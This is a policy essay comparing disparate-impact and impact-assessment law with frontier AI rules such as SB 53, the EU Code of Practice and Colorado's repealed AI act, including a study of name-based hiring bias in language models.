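The usual measure of disparity is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. A 1978 guideline from federal agencies generally treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. This employer would have needed to select at least 48 women to meet that threshold. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a ratio below 0.80 as prima facie evidence, which the employer must answer by showing that its method is job-related. New York City's Local Law 144 also relies on impact ratios.

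The guideline is a rule of thumb, and it can mislead in both directions. In the example, an employer who ignored sex would produce a gap that large less than 2 per cent of the time. If the employer instead took 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio would be 0.67, which looks worse, but chance would produce a gap at least that big about two times in three. An employer that takes 60 per cent of 10,000 men and 50 per cent of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.83, even though chance would almost never produce that gap.

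The ratio also depends on whether selections or rejections are counted. If 99 of 100 men and 95 of 100 women pass a screening, the ratio of selection rates is a comfortable 0.96, even though the employer has rejected women five times as often as men.

The ratio is an easy way to find cases that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't settle them. An employer may be able to justify a practice that produces a low ratio, and may have treated people unfairly despite a high one. Frontier AI law has no comparable screening test for the harms it covers.

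### Deaths and dollars

The figures in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion, come with conditions. The model must contribute materially to the harm, a single incident must cause all of it, and the dollar figure counts only damage to or loss of property. The incident must also take one of a few forms. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. (New York's RAISE Act originally required 100 casualties, so legislators have treated the number as negotiable.)

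Discrimination doesn't fit this definition at any scale. A hiring model that wrongly rejected 100,000 people and cost each of them $20,000 in wages would do $2 billion in harm. But lost wages are not damage to property, the rejections happen one at a time in different offices, and biased screening is not one of the listed forms. Lowering the dollar threshold wouldn't change the result.

There is a reasonable case for leaving discrimination out of the definition of harm, provided the older civil rights laws keep working. Title VII and other civil rights statutes already forbade discrimination by software when California's legislature took up frontier models, whereas few laws required developers to take precautions before someone made a pathogen.

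### Large-scale discrimination in the EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is broader. Article 3(65) covers risks with a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or its foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, includes harmful bias and discrimination among its examples. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, trace that recital almost entirely to the Hiroshima code of conduct, the G7's code for developers of advanced AI. The reference to discrimination therefore came from another document on frontier AI, and only indirectly, if at all, from automated-decision law.

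The same article limits systemic risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" that set the most advanced models apart. This restriction caused most of the later trouble, because much weaker software can also discriminate and has done so for decades.

The independent experts who drafted the Code of Practice had to turn this definition into a list. Their first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, included "large-scale discrimination" as one of six risks that every signatory would treat as systemic. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published a month later, narrowed the entry to illegal discrimination arising from a model's own tendencies, excluding deliberate misuse. The drafters gave two examples of how this could happen: companies might use models widely in "high-stakes automated decision systems",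 or build applications on a model and carry its discriminatory patterns into many downstream systems.

This is probably the clearest use of automated-decision law in the drafting of frontier AI rules. The draft borrowed the harm but not the test for it, since it had no impact ratio and no equivalent of the less discriminatory alternative. To determine what counted as illegal, a provider would have had to consult EU equality law, where the concept of "indirect discrimination" closely resembles disparate impact.

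The entry lasted less than three months. The third draft, of March 2025, cut the compulsory list to four risks and moved non-discrimination to a list of optional ones.

| Version | Risks that signatories must treat as systemic | Where discrimination stood |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the compulsory list |
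| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN risks; large-scale manipulation; loss of human oversight; large-scale illegal discrimination | On the compulsory list, limited to a model's own tendencies |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | On the optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example to consider when identifying other risks |

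The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is a little stronger than the third draft. Signatories must draw on a set of examples, including risks to non-discrimination, when they compile their list of possible risks. "Discriminatory bias" also remains among the possible sources of systemic risk. But a risk requires full assessment only if it has certain essential characteristics, including being specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer that concludes its model is no more biased than weaker models can therefore probably skip the full assessment for discrimination. Providers must always assess the other four risks, according to a summary by Georgetown University's CSET.

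The chairs of the drafting group wanted this reading. In their statement accompanying the final text, they urged the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities.

### Who should answer for a biased model

The drafters justified the downgrade by saying that other laws handle such risks better, including the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, finds a gap in each of them. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage only the risks they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying information. A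 small firm that builds a CV screener on someone else's model can't retrain the model, so perhaps no one is legally responsible for bias in the model.

That overstates the firm's helplessness, since it could remove names from the CVs or buy a different model. But the point about scale is good. A biased manager affects one office, but if a thousand companies build hiring tools on one biased model, the bias can turn up in all of them, and an applicant it disadvantages can't escape it by applying elsewhere. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues add that the developer is often the only party able to inspect and clean the training data.

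It is less clear whether the Act already requires developers to act on this. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), the Act's lead negotiators told the responsible Commissioner that once a model counts as systemic, its provider must assess every systemic risk it may pose, including to fundamental rights, with no further narrowing. This reading has to account for the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in the definition of systemic risk. CDT offers a better answer by arguing that some bias grows with capability, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but also showed more prejudice against it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) proposes amending the Act so that systemic risk no longer depends on the most advanced models or on effects on the EU market. That would settle the question,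 though proposing an amendment comes close to conceding that the present text is an obstacle.

The argument for making deployers responsible for discrimination is mostly about measurement. An impact ratio cannot be calculated for a model on a developer's server, because there is no pool of applicants and nobody selecting from it. The employer's defence that the test relates to the job cannot be assessed either, because there is no job.

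Even with the same model and applicant pool, the ratio depends on where the employer sets the passing score. Suppose a model's scores for men and women follow the same bell curve, except that the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If an employer sets the passing score so that half the men pass, 42 per cent of the women will pass, for a ratio of 0.84. If another sets it so that 5 per cent of the men pass, about 3.3 per cent of the women will pass, for a ratio of 0.65. Only the second employer falls below four-fifths, and the developer could not have given either employer the right ratio without knowing its passing score.

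The drafters had partly anticipated this in the second draft. One of their criteria for choosing risks was that providers could meaningfully assess them, and they acknowledged that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk without being able to reduce it. Researchers can test what a developer can learn about bias without an applicant pool.

### Fourteen models as recruiters

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models to act as a hiring manager. For about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, they created pairs of fictitious candidates with the same education, work history, age and sex. Only the names differed, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs, seeing one candidate at a time and deciding yes or no on whether to offer a telephone interview, so the study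 measured shortlisting rather than ranking.

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. It gave both candidates the same answer in about 94 per cent of pairs. In the rest, it chose the white-sounding name 953 times and the Black-sounding name 443 times. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with results favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points.

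These gaps are in percentage points, and a small gap can mean a low impact ratio. In a 2004 field experiment that Gao and colleagues took as a model, employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with white-sounding names about 3.2 points more often. Few applicants got a call, so the ratio was about 0.67. If a language model with a 3-point gap selected half of all applicants for interviews, its ratio would be around 0.94.

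The experiment does show that a developer can run a useful test before release. A candidate's name should make no difference in any job, so the developer can run the test without real applicants or a theory of what the job requires. The variation between models also suggests that developers influence the results. Gao and colleagues think the reversal reflects changes in post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. They did not test that explanation, but few employers could have caused the change.

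However, the test measured something closer to disparate treatment than to disparate impact, because the candidates in each pair had the same record. Real disparities often arise because records differ between groups, as with the mothers' employment gaps. A model could therefore pass this test perfectly and still produce a ratio of 0.70 in actual use, which only the deployer can see. The prompts were also bare, the researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could, and much of the panel consisted of small or cheap models that are now far from the frontier.

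The results also fit poorly with frontier law's compute thresholds. The largest racial gap appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta trained on roughly 15 trillion word fragments. That implies about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B showed no clear racial gap. One pair of models is weak evidence, and the dialect research found the opposite pattern, but a duty that began at the EU threshold would miss the worst result in the study. If developers should have to test for this kind of bias, the duty belongs in the rules for all general-purpose models.

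### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Leaving discrimination to other laws works only if those laws are in force and enforced. In March 2025, the EU drafters pointed to the AI Act's high-risk rules, most of which were then due to start in August 2026. They now start in December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, the federal government has been withdrawing from disparate impact altogether.

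An executive order of 23 April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change. The biggest result so far in lending concerns Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had included language that Congress intended an "effects test", the credit-law name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule on 22 April 2026 that removes the test, effective 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). By the time it published the rule, the bureau had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, Venable's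 *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports.

Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* summarises the bureau's argument that the credit statute lacks the language about effects found in other laws, and that the old regulation relied only on legislative history. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the age-discrimination and housing statutes but has never decided the question for credit. NCLC answers that Congress, the courts and regulators had consistently taken the opposite view for 50 years. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Since 2024, courts have owed no deference to an agency's reading of a statute.

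A lender that intentionally treats applicants differently still breaks the law. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some states have their own rules. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the change will matter most for credit cards, personal loans, car finance and some small-business credit. A card issuer whose scoring model produces a ratio of 0.70 no longer has to justify it to the CFPB.

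Employment law is harder to change this way. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so the president can tell agencies to stop bringing cases but can't repeal the doctrine, and workers can still sue. Gao and colleagues mention a June 2026 ruling in which a federal judge in California required Workday to face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age. Most of the largest American companies use Workday's screening software.

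### xAI's challenge to Colorado's law

The retreat reached state AI law through a lawsuit that xAI, the frontier developer that makes the Grok chatbot, filed against Colorado's attorney general on 9 April 2026. The suit challenged the state's 2024 statute, then due to take effect on 30 June, which required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination.

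According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), xAI argued that the statute violated the First Amendment by compelling speech and discriminating by viewpoint, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and denied equal protection. The speech claim is the most ambitious. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports that xAI called developing a model an "expressive act" and said the statute would force it to change its training data and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) to match the state's views.

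Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case, the federal government's first intervention against a state's regulation of AI, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado's law violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

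The exemption was easier to attack because it expressly permitted unequal treatment. The attack on disparate impact itself is weaker, because a company can often reduce a disparity by dropping an input such as employment gaps, a change that treats every applicant alike. A company can also overcorrect, and civil rights lawyers of any persuasion should see a problem with a model that prefers Black-sounding names on identical CVs. But Colorado's statute can't have caused that preference, because it had not taken effect when developers released the models that show it.

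The court allowed the Justice Department to intervene, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). It also granted a joint motion to stay enforcement and, HR Dive reports, gave xAI 28 days after any new rules or replacement statute to seek an injunction or amend its complaint. Colorado replaced the statute in May, before the court ruled on any of the constitutional claims.

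The speech claim could matter more to frontier AI law than to hiring law. If building a model is protected expression, a duty to train it to refuse help with pathogens also forces a developer to change its data and prompts as the state requires. A government would have a far stronger justification for that duty than for a hiring rule and might well win, but it would have to defend the duty in court as a restriction on speech. SB 53 is less vulnerable to this challenge because it mostly requires developers to publish and report information, although American courts sometimes strike down disclosure requirements too.

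## Impact assessments and frontier risk reports

The Colorado statute that xAI challenged also required most businesses to write an impact assessment, an analysis of a system's purpose, likely harms and safeguards, for any system they used in consequential decisions. Colorado dropped that requirement in May 2026. That same year, New York and Illinois followed California in requiring the largest frontier developers to publish accounts of how they handle catastrophic risk. In both kinds of document, a company describes the dangers of its own product and what it has done about them, but the two differ in what the company has to know before it can start writing.

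### From environmental review to Colorado

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, traces the assessment of algorithms back to the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, the US environmental review statute. Courts applied the Act to any project that needed federal money or a permit, so private companies have written impact assessments for as long as governments have. The duty is procedural, so an agency can still build a dam after properly studying the damage it will do.

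*Obligations to assess* (Oduro, Moss and Metcalf, 2022) describes how legislators later copied impact assessments into urban planning, human rights and data protection. In data protection, Article 35 of the GDPR requires an assessment when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It lists automated evaluations that lead to legal or similarly significant decisions as one such case. The organisation must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out safeguards. If the risk would stay high without further measures, the organisation must consult the regulator before it begins processing.

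Canada turned the assessment into a scored questionnaire. A federal department answers questions about the system, the decision and the data, and its score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four impact levels. Level I runs up to 25 per cent and covers effects that are slight and easily reversed, while Level IV starts above 75 per cent and covers very serious, irreversible ones. Further questions score the department's safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80 per cent of those points gets a 15 per cent reduction in its impact score. A benefits system that scored 55 per cent would start in Level III, where a human must make the final decision. The reduction would bring it down to Level II, which does not have that requirement.

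The score, not the department completing the assessment, determines the consequences. But the department still answers the questions itself, and it might not complete the assessment at all. Selbst cites a 2021 news report in which Canada's privacy commissioner said that the Department of National Defence had skirted the rules.

The AI Act requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment", which the European Parliament added in 2023, arguing that the deployer knows best how a system will affect people. Parliament's draft covered every deployer of a high-risk system and required, among other things, an analysis of environmental effects and of harm to marginalised groups. *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* (Waem and Demircan, 2023) reports that the Council wanted to limit the duty to public authorities, on the ground that private companies would face similar duties under another law.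 The final Article 27 falls between the two positions, covering public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how, when and how often they will use the system, which groups it will affect, the specific risks to those groups, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

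Colorado's 2024 act required public and private deployers to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification. Developers had to supply the documentation that deployers needed for the assessment.

### One template, two systems

Colorado's 2024 act listed seven things every impact assessment had to contain. The table applies them to a hypothetical lender's scoring system and to a general-purpose model, as its developer would assess it just before release.

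| Required content | Scoring system for home loans | General-purpose model before release |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended uses, context and benefits | Predicts whether Colorado applicants will repay; loan officers see the score; decisions take a day instead of a week | Cannot be filled in, beyond "a wide range of tasks" |
| Foreseeable risks of discrimination, and steps taken against them | In a test on last year's files, approved 62 per cent of white and 51 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.82; removing ZIP codes had raised it from 0.76 | Cannot be filled in for any actual decision; the developer can report tests such as swapping names on a CV |
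| Categories of input data, and outputs | Income, debts and payment history; a score from 0 to 100 | Any text, image or file; any text or code |
| Data used to customise the system | The lender's own loans since 2015 | None yet; each customer may add its own |
| Performance metrics and known limitations | Share of defaults predicted; unreliable for people with short credit histories | Scores on general benchmarks, unconnected to any particular use |
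| Transparency measures, including notice to consumers | A notice on the application form | Cannot be filled in, because nobody is applying for anything |
| Monitoring and safeguards after deployment | Quarterly comparison of scores with repayments; loan officers can override | Filters and misuse monitoring on the developer's own service, but nothing on copies that others run |

In the last column, the rows on purpose, harm to a group and the person affected are blank or nearly blank. The row on inputs and outputs is accurate but useless. The developer has plenty to report about performance, but a mathematics benchmark score would not help a regulator decide whether to worry.

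The template fails for a general-purpose model on the developer's server, but every row can be filled in again if the lender uses that model to read its loan files.

### Ball's dentist

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies, made the best-known case against using these assessments for general-purpose models in Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*. Ball accepts that a bank might sensibly stop to check its historical data before training a loan model on it, since the project is large and slow and the bank knows what the model is for. His objection to extending the same duty to chatbots has four steps.

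1. An assessment has to start from a system's purpose, intended uses and context.
2. A general-purpose model has no fixed purpose, and a business learns what it is good for by using it.
3. The business can therefore describe only the uses it already has in mind, and it must write or revise the paperwork whenever it finds another.
4. Businesses that are using such a model well find new uses all the time, so the duty will mainly discourage them from looking.

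Ball gives the example of a small dental practice owner who asks a new model to help with invoices and forms. Within about 15 seconds, the model designs a system that could cut the time spent on paperwork by 80 per cent. Over the next 45 seconds, without being asked, it predicts each patient's future dental needs and builds a pricing model projected to raise revenue by 11 to 14 per cent. New prices could affect what some protected group pays for care, so the dentist probably has to file an impact assessment with the state. The assessment's first item is the system's purpose, and the dentist has little idea what the system can do. Trying it out in the practice would help, but the dentist must describe its planned use before doing so.

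Ball's example is a weaker objection to Colorado's act than it looks. The act covered only systems that played a part in a consequential decision. Filling in invoices doesn't determine a patient's access to care or its price, and neither does a trial on made-up patient records, which is how Ball's dentist begins. The duty would have arisen when the dentist adopted the pricing model, and by then the system's purpose would have been to set prices. One commenter on the essay thought it irresponsible to change a business that much without understanding the system, whatever the law required. Colorado also exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees on certain conditions, including that they did not train the system on their own data. Most dental practices are that small, but one that built a pricing model from its patient records might have lost the exemption.

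Ball's argument is much stronger for a company with 5,000 employees. Any manager there can turn a chatbot into a hiring tool by pasting in six CVs, and the company will not know that it owes an assessment unless it monitors its employees. Ball predicts this monitoring, along with central committees that approve every use and plans that nobody dares to change. The act let one assessment cover a "comparable set" of systems, but did not make clear whether several uses of one model would count as a set. An earlier essay, Hyperdimensional's *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, warns that some proposals might require a separate assessment for each use. Ball's prediction is plausible, but nobody can check it because the act never took effect.

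The earlier essay also argues that environmental review has made it hard to build things in America, and that assessments of algorithms will have the same effect. The comparison is imperfect because opponents of a project can sue over a flawed environmental study and delay construction for years, whereas only Colorado's attorney general could enforce the 2024 act. No rival or campaign group could have stopped a lender by finding a flaw in its paperwork.

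Ball wanted to fix this by exempting generative foundation models completely. A lender that used a simple statistical score would then have had to write an assessment, while a competitor that asked a chatbot which applicants to refuse would not. Exempting the developer makes more sense than exempting the lender, because only the lender can fill in the template.

### The Code of Practice's risk cycle

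The frontier rules start from a list of harms. The fullest version is the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. A provider that signs the Code first writes a framework for assessing and reducing systemic risk across all its models. It then takes each model through a risk assessment cycle before release.

The provider lists the systemic risks that its model might pose, including the four compulsory ones, and writes scenarios for each. A scenario for biological weapons might describe a person with a biology degree who uses the model to grow and release a known pathogen.

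To analyse the risks, the provider collects information that does not depend on the model, such as published research, expert interviews and records of past incidents. It also tests the model. In this case it might give novices laboratory tasks, let half of them use the model, and compare the results. The provider then estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be, and may express the estimate as a word such as "moderate" instead of a number.

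To decide whether each compulsory risk is acceptable, the provider must have defined measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Suppose the next tier begins where novices complete half of the laboratory tasks with the model's help, and novices in the trial complete 40 per cent. The provider has to add a safety margin, because the testers may not have drawn out the model's full capability, the model may improve after release, and the safeguards may fail. A margin of 15 percentage points would bring the result to 55 per cent, so the provider would have to treat the model as having reached the tier.

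A provider that finds a risk unacceptable has to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards, such as filtering questions about pathogens or limiting access to vetted users, and repeat the assessment. Signatories promise to proceed only when they judge the risk acceptable. Among the older assessments, the closest equivalent to this promise is the GDPR's duty to consult the regulator. The American environmental statute has no equivalent.

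The provider gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, a Model Report by the day of release. A provider acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. In the report, the provider must justify its decision to proceed and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The provider must update the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a better model is about to replace them. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The provider publishes only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

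### SB 53's three documents

California spreads similar material over three documents, which the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out.

Large frontier developers must publish a framework and comply with it. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

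Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions, along with a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. A developer can put all of this in a system card, which most laboratories already publish with a new model.

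The third document is a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under the act, large developers send it to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or at another reasonable interval they choose.

SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks and publish results, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* undersells the act by dismissing these requirements as mere "disclosure of intentions". The criticism is fairer when applied to the thresholds, for which the act sets no minimum. A developer could comply by publishing a threshold so high that no model it plans to build would reach it. The Code at least makes the provider justify its tiers to a regulator. In its analysis of the bill, the California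 Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach".

### Harms instead of purposes

Assessing a model against listed harms is a good answer to most of Ball's argument. A developer can test whether a model helps a novice grow a pathogen without knowing why people will use the model. The paperwork also falls on far fewer companies, and a dentist who finds a new use for a model has no obligations under either regime. Ball feared the burden on hundreds of thousands of businesses, whereas the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 providers.

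Still, the quality of a developer's assessment depends on the list of risks it works from. SB 53's list is closed, so a developer has no duty to assess a danger that the act does not list, even if a new model turns out to pose it. The Code is more open because signatories must also look for further systemic risks and include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. This approach costs more and gives a less definite result, because a developer can show that it ran a named test but can't easily show that it looked hard enough for surprises.

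The developer also has to consider uses again when it estimates the risk a capability poses. The model in the laboratory trial scores 40 per cent however it is released, but it is more dangerous as a free download than as a service for vetted hospital researchers. The Code therefore requires the Model Report to describe how people have used the model and how the provider expects them to use it, and to explain the uncertainties. If use changes materially and undermines the case for releasing the model, the provider has to update the report. Ball's complaint that each new use needs new paperwork applies here in a mild form. The burden is tolerable because only the developer has to update its paperwork, and only for changes large enough to affect a catastrophic risk.

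Capability thresholds do not work for discrimination, because a model does not become biased at a particular level of capability, and the size of the harm depends on who uses the model and on whom. A lender's assessment has to be about the lender's use, so the older impact assessment template remains the right one for it.

### What the frontier reports inherited

Most of the distinctive content of the frontier reports comes from the companies' own safety policies. The evidence for SB 53 is unusually direct, because the legislature stated in the act's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Capability thresholds, safeguards tied to those thresholds and protection of model weights are standard in those policies and absent from the seven items in Colorado's act.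 The Code contains the same three elements and adds forecasts of when the provider will reach the next tier.

The Code takes its sequence of steps from corporate risk management, in which companies ordinarily identify risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and treat those that are not. The international standard ISO 31000 sets out this sequence for organisations of every kind. This sequence fits Kaminski's category of enterprise risk management better than it fits environmental review.

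The remaining evidence that frontier risk reports borrow from impact assessments is fairly thin. Both kinds of document come early in a system's life and need revision after a substantial modification. SB 53's request for "intended uses" could come from impact assessments, or from model cards, the short information sheets that researchers at Google proposed in 2019. Model cards also have a section on intended use, and SB 53 names them as an acceptable format. Some typical features of impact assessments are missing. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a developer to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, to show that releasing it is necessary, or to consult the people it may harm, although the Code lists surveys and community consultations among its optional methods.

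"Parallel" is therefore a better word than "borrowed" for most of it.

### The assessor controls the information

Companies know far more about their systems than regulators do. Selbst, who examines this imbalance, considers impact assessments most useful when a project's effects are unknown and hard to measure, the people who could estimate them have too little reason to do so, and the public has no other way to find out. Frontier models meet these conditions better than loan scoring does. Outsiders can calculate a lender's refusal rates if they have its records, but they can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access.

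The same conditions make the assessment unreliable, because the company that knows most also writes the document. It decides what to test, how hard to test it and how to describe the result. It also has an interest in reading its duties narrowly. If an engineer writes that a model might help someone make a pathogen, lawyers for any victims could use that document against the company. Oduro and colleagues noticed the same problem in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill in Congress that left companies in charge of their own assessments, though it directed them to consult outsiders.

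Selbst distinguishes two aims of an assessment, which this problem affects to different degrees. The first is to make designers think about harm while they can still change the design. Fear of liability and the pursuit of profit both work against this aim, and Selbst expects it to be difficult to achieve in the short term. The second is to build a record that regulators can learn from. This can succeed even if many companies comply half-heartedly, provided they report honestly enough for their documents to be compared.

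SB 53 is weakest on comparison between developers. Its findings call for "standardized, and objective" reporting, but each developer defines its own thresholds, so one company's second tier may be another's fourth. Developers may also redact what they must to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Code's random samples are a modest but useful help. A provider that reports that its model refused dangerous requests must attach examples it did not select, and the AI Office can ask for more.

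An outsider could check the rest, which is the argument for independent audits. Selbst is wary of private assessors too, because their income depends on the companies they assess.

### The repeal of Colorado's assessments

Colorado's Senate approved the state's act on 3 May 2024 and the House on 8 May, according to Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May while expressing "reservations". The act was due to take effect in February 2026. Attempts to amend it failed in the regular 2025 session. Polis then called a special session, partly to reconsider it, and the legislature delayed the start date to 30 June 2026.

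The act was repealed before then. After xAI sued, a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the original act in the Senate, also sponsored the replacement.

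Colorado's new statute still requires developers to tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known harmful uses, training data and limitations, and both must keep records for three years. These disclosures and records provide some of the information needed for an impact assessment, but the statute no longer requires anyone to put it together and judge whether a particular use is likely to discriminate. The Colorado General Assembly also removed the duty of care, the compulsory risk management programmes and the reports to the attorney general.

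Goodwin cites concern about overregulation as one reason for the change. Polis wanted less state regulation of AI and had backed a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on it. The lawsuit was another reason, since removing the challenged provisions could end the case before a court ruled on them. Supporters can also argue that the assessments were unnecessary because developers and deployers are liable under the state's existing discrimination statutes when these systems influence a decision, which the new law makes explicit, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains.

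The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, opposed the repeal. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that the repeal removed important safety and testing requirements, that many of the industries likely to use such systems are exempt from what remains, and that individuals still cannot sue under the act. The loss of testing is the most serious of these. Liability for discrimination helps only if somebody discovers it, and a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. The pattern is visible in the employer's records, but the act no longer requires the employer to look for it.

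Legislators elsewhere were adopting frontier risk reports when Colorado repealed its impact assessments, so the repeal doesn't show a general turn against assessments. Frontier reports apply to a few rich companies, most of which already wrote something similar. Colorado's assessments would have applied to employers, landlords, insurers and clinics across the state, many of which had never written one and had influence in the legislature. The assessments also concerned discrimination, which the federal government was attacking as a basis for regulation, while the frontier reports concerned weapons and loss of control. None of this shows which document does more good. Colorado repealed the requirement before any deployer had to complete an assessment, so no one measured the burden that supporters of repeal feared or the protection that its opponents expected.

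## Independent audits

After Colorado's repeal, employers there do not have to check their own records for signs of discrimination. New York City requires an outside auditor to do such a check. Several frontier AI laws and bills also provide for outside reviews. Their drafters mostly call these reviews audits, although the work has little in common with New York's audits.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an outcome audit, in which the auditor uses hiring records to count how often the software selected people from each group. This audit needs data on decisions about real applicants. Illinois will require a compliance audit, in which the auditor reads a frontier developer's documents and questions its staff to find out whether the company followed the law and its own published framework. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for example by trying to get it to explain how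 to grow a pathogen, and depends more on access to the model than to company documents.

A good result on one of these is little evidence of a good result on the others. A developer can follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model, if the framework allows it. A hiring tool can select every group at the same rate and still measure nothing useful. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a journalist, Hilke Schellmann, who got consistently high scores from a hiring tool while reading an irrelevant Wikipedia entry aloud in German. If everyone could fool the tool equally well, it would pass an outcome audit with perfect ratios.

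### How Local Law 144 works

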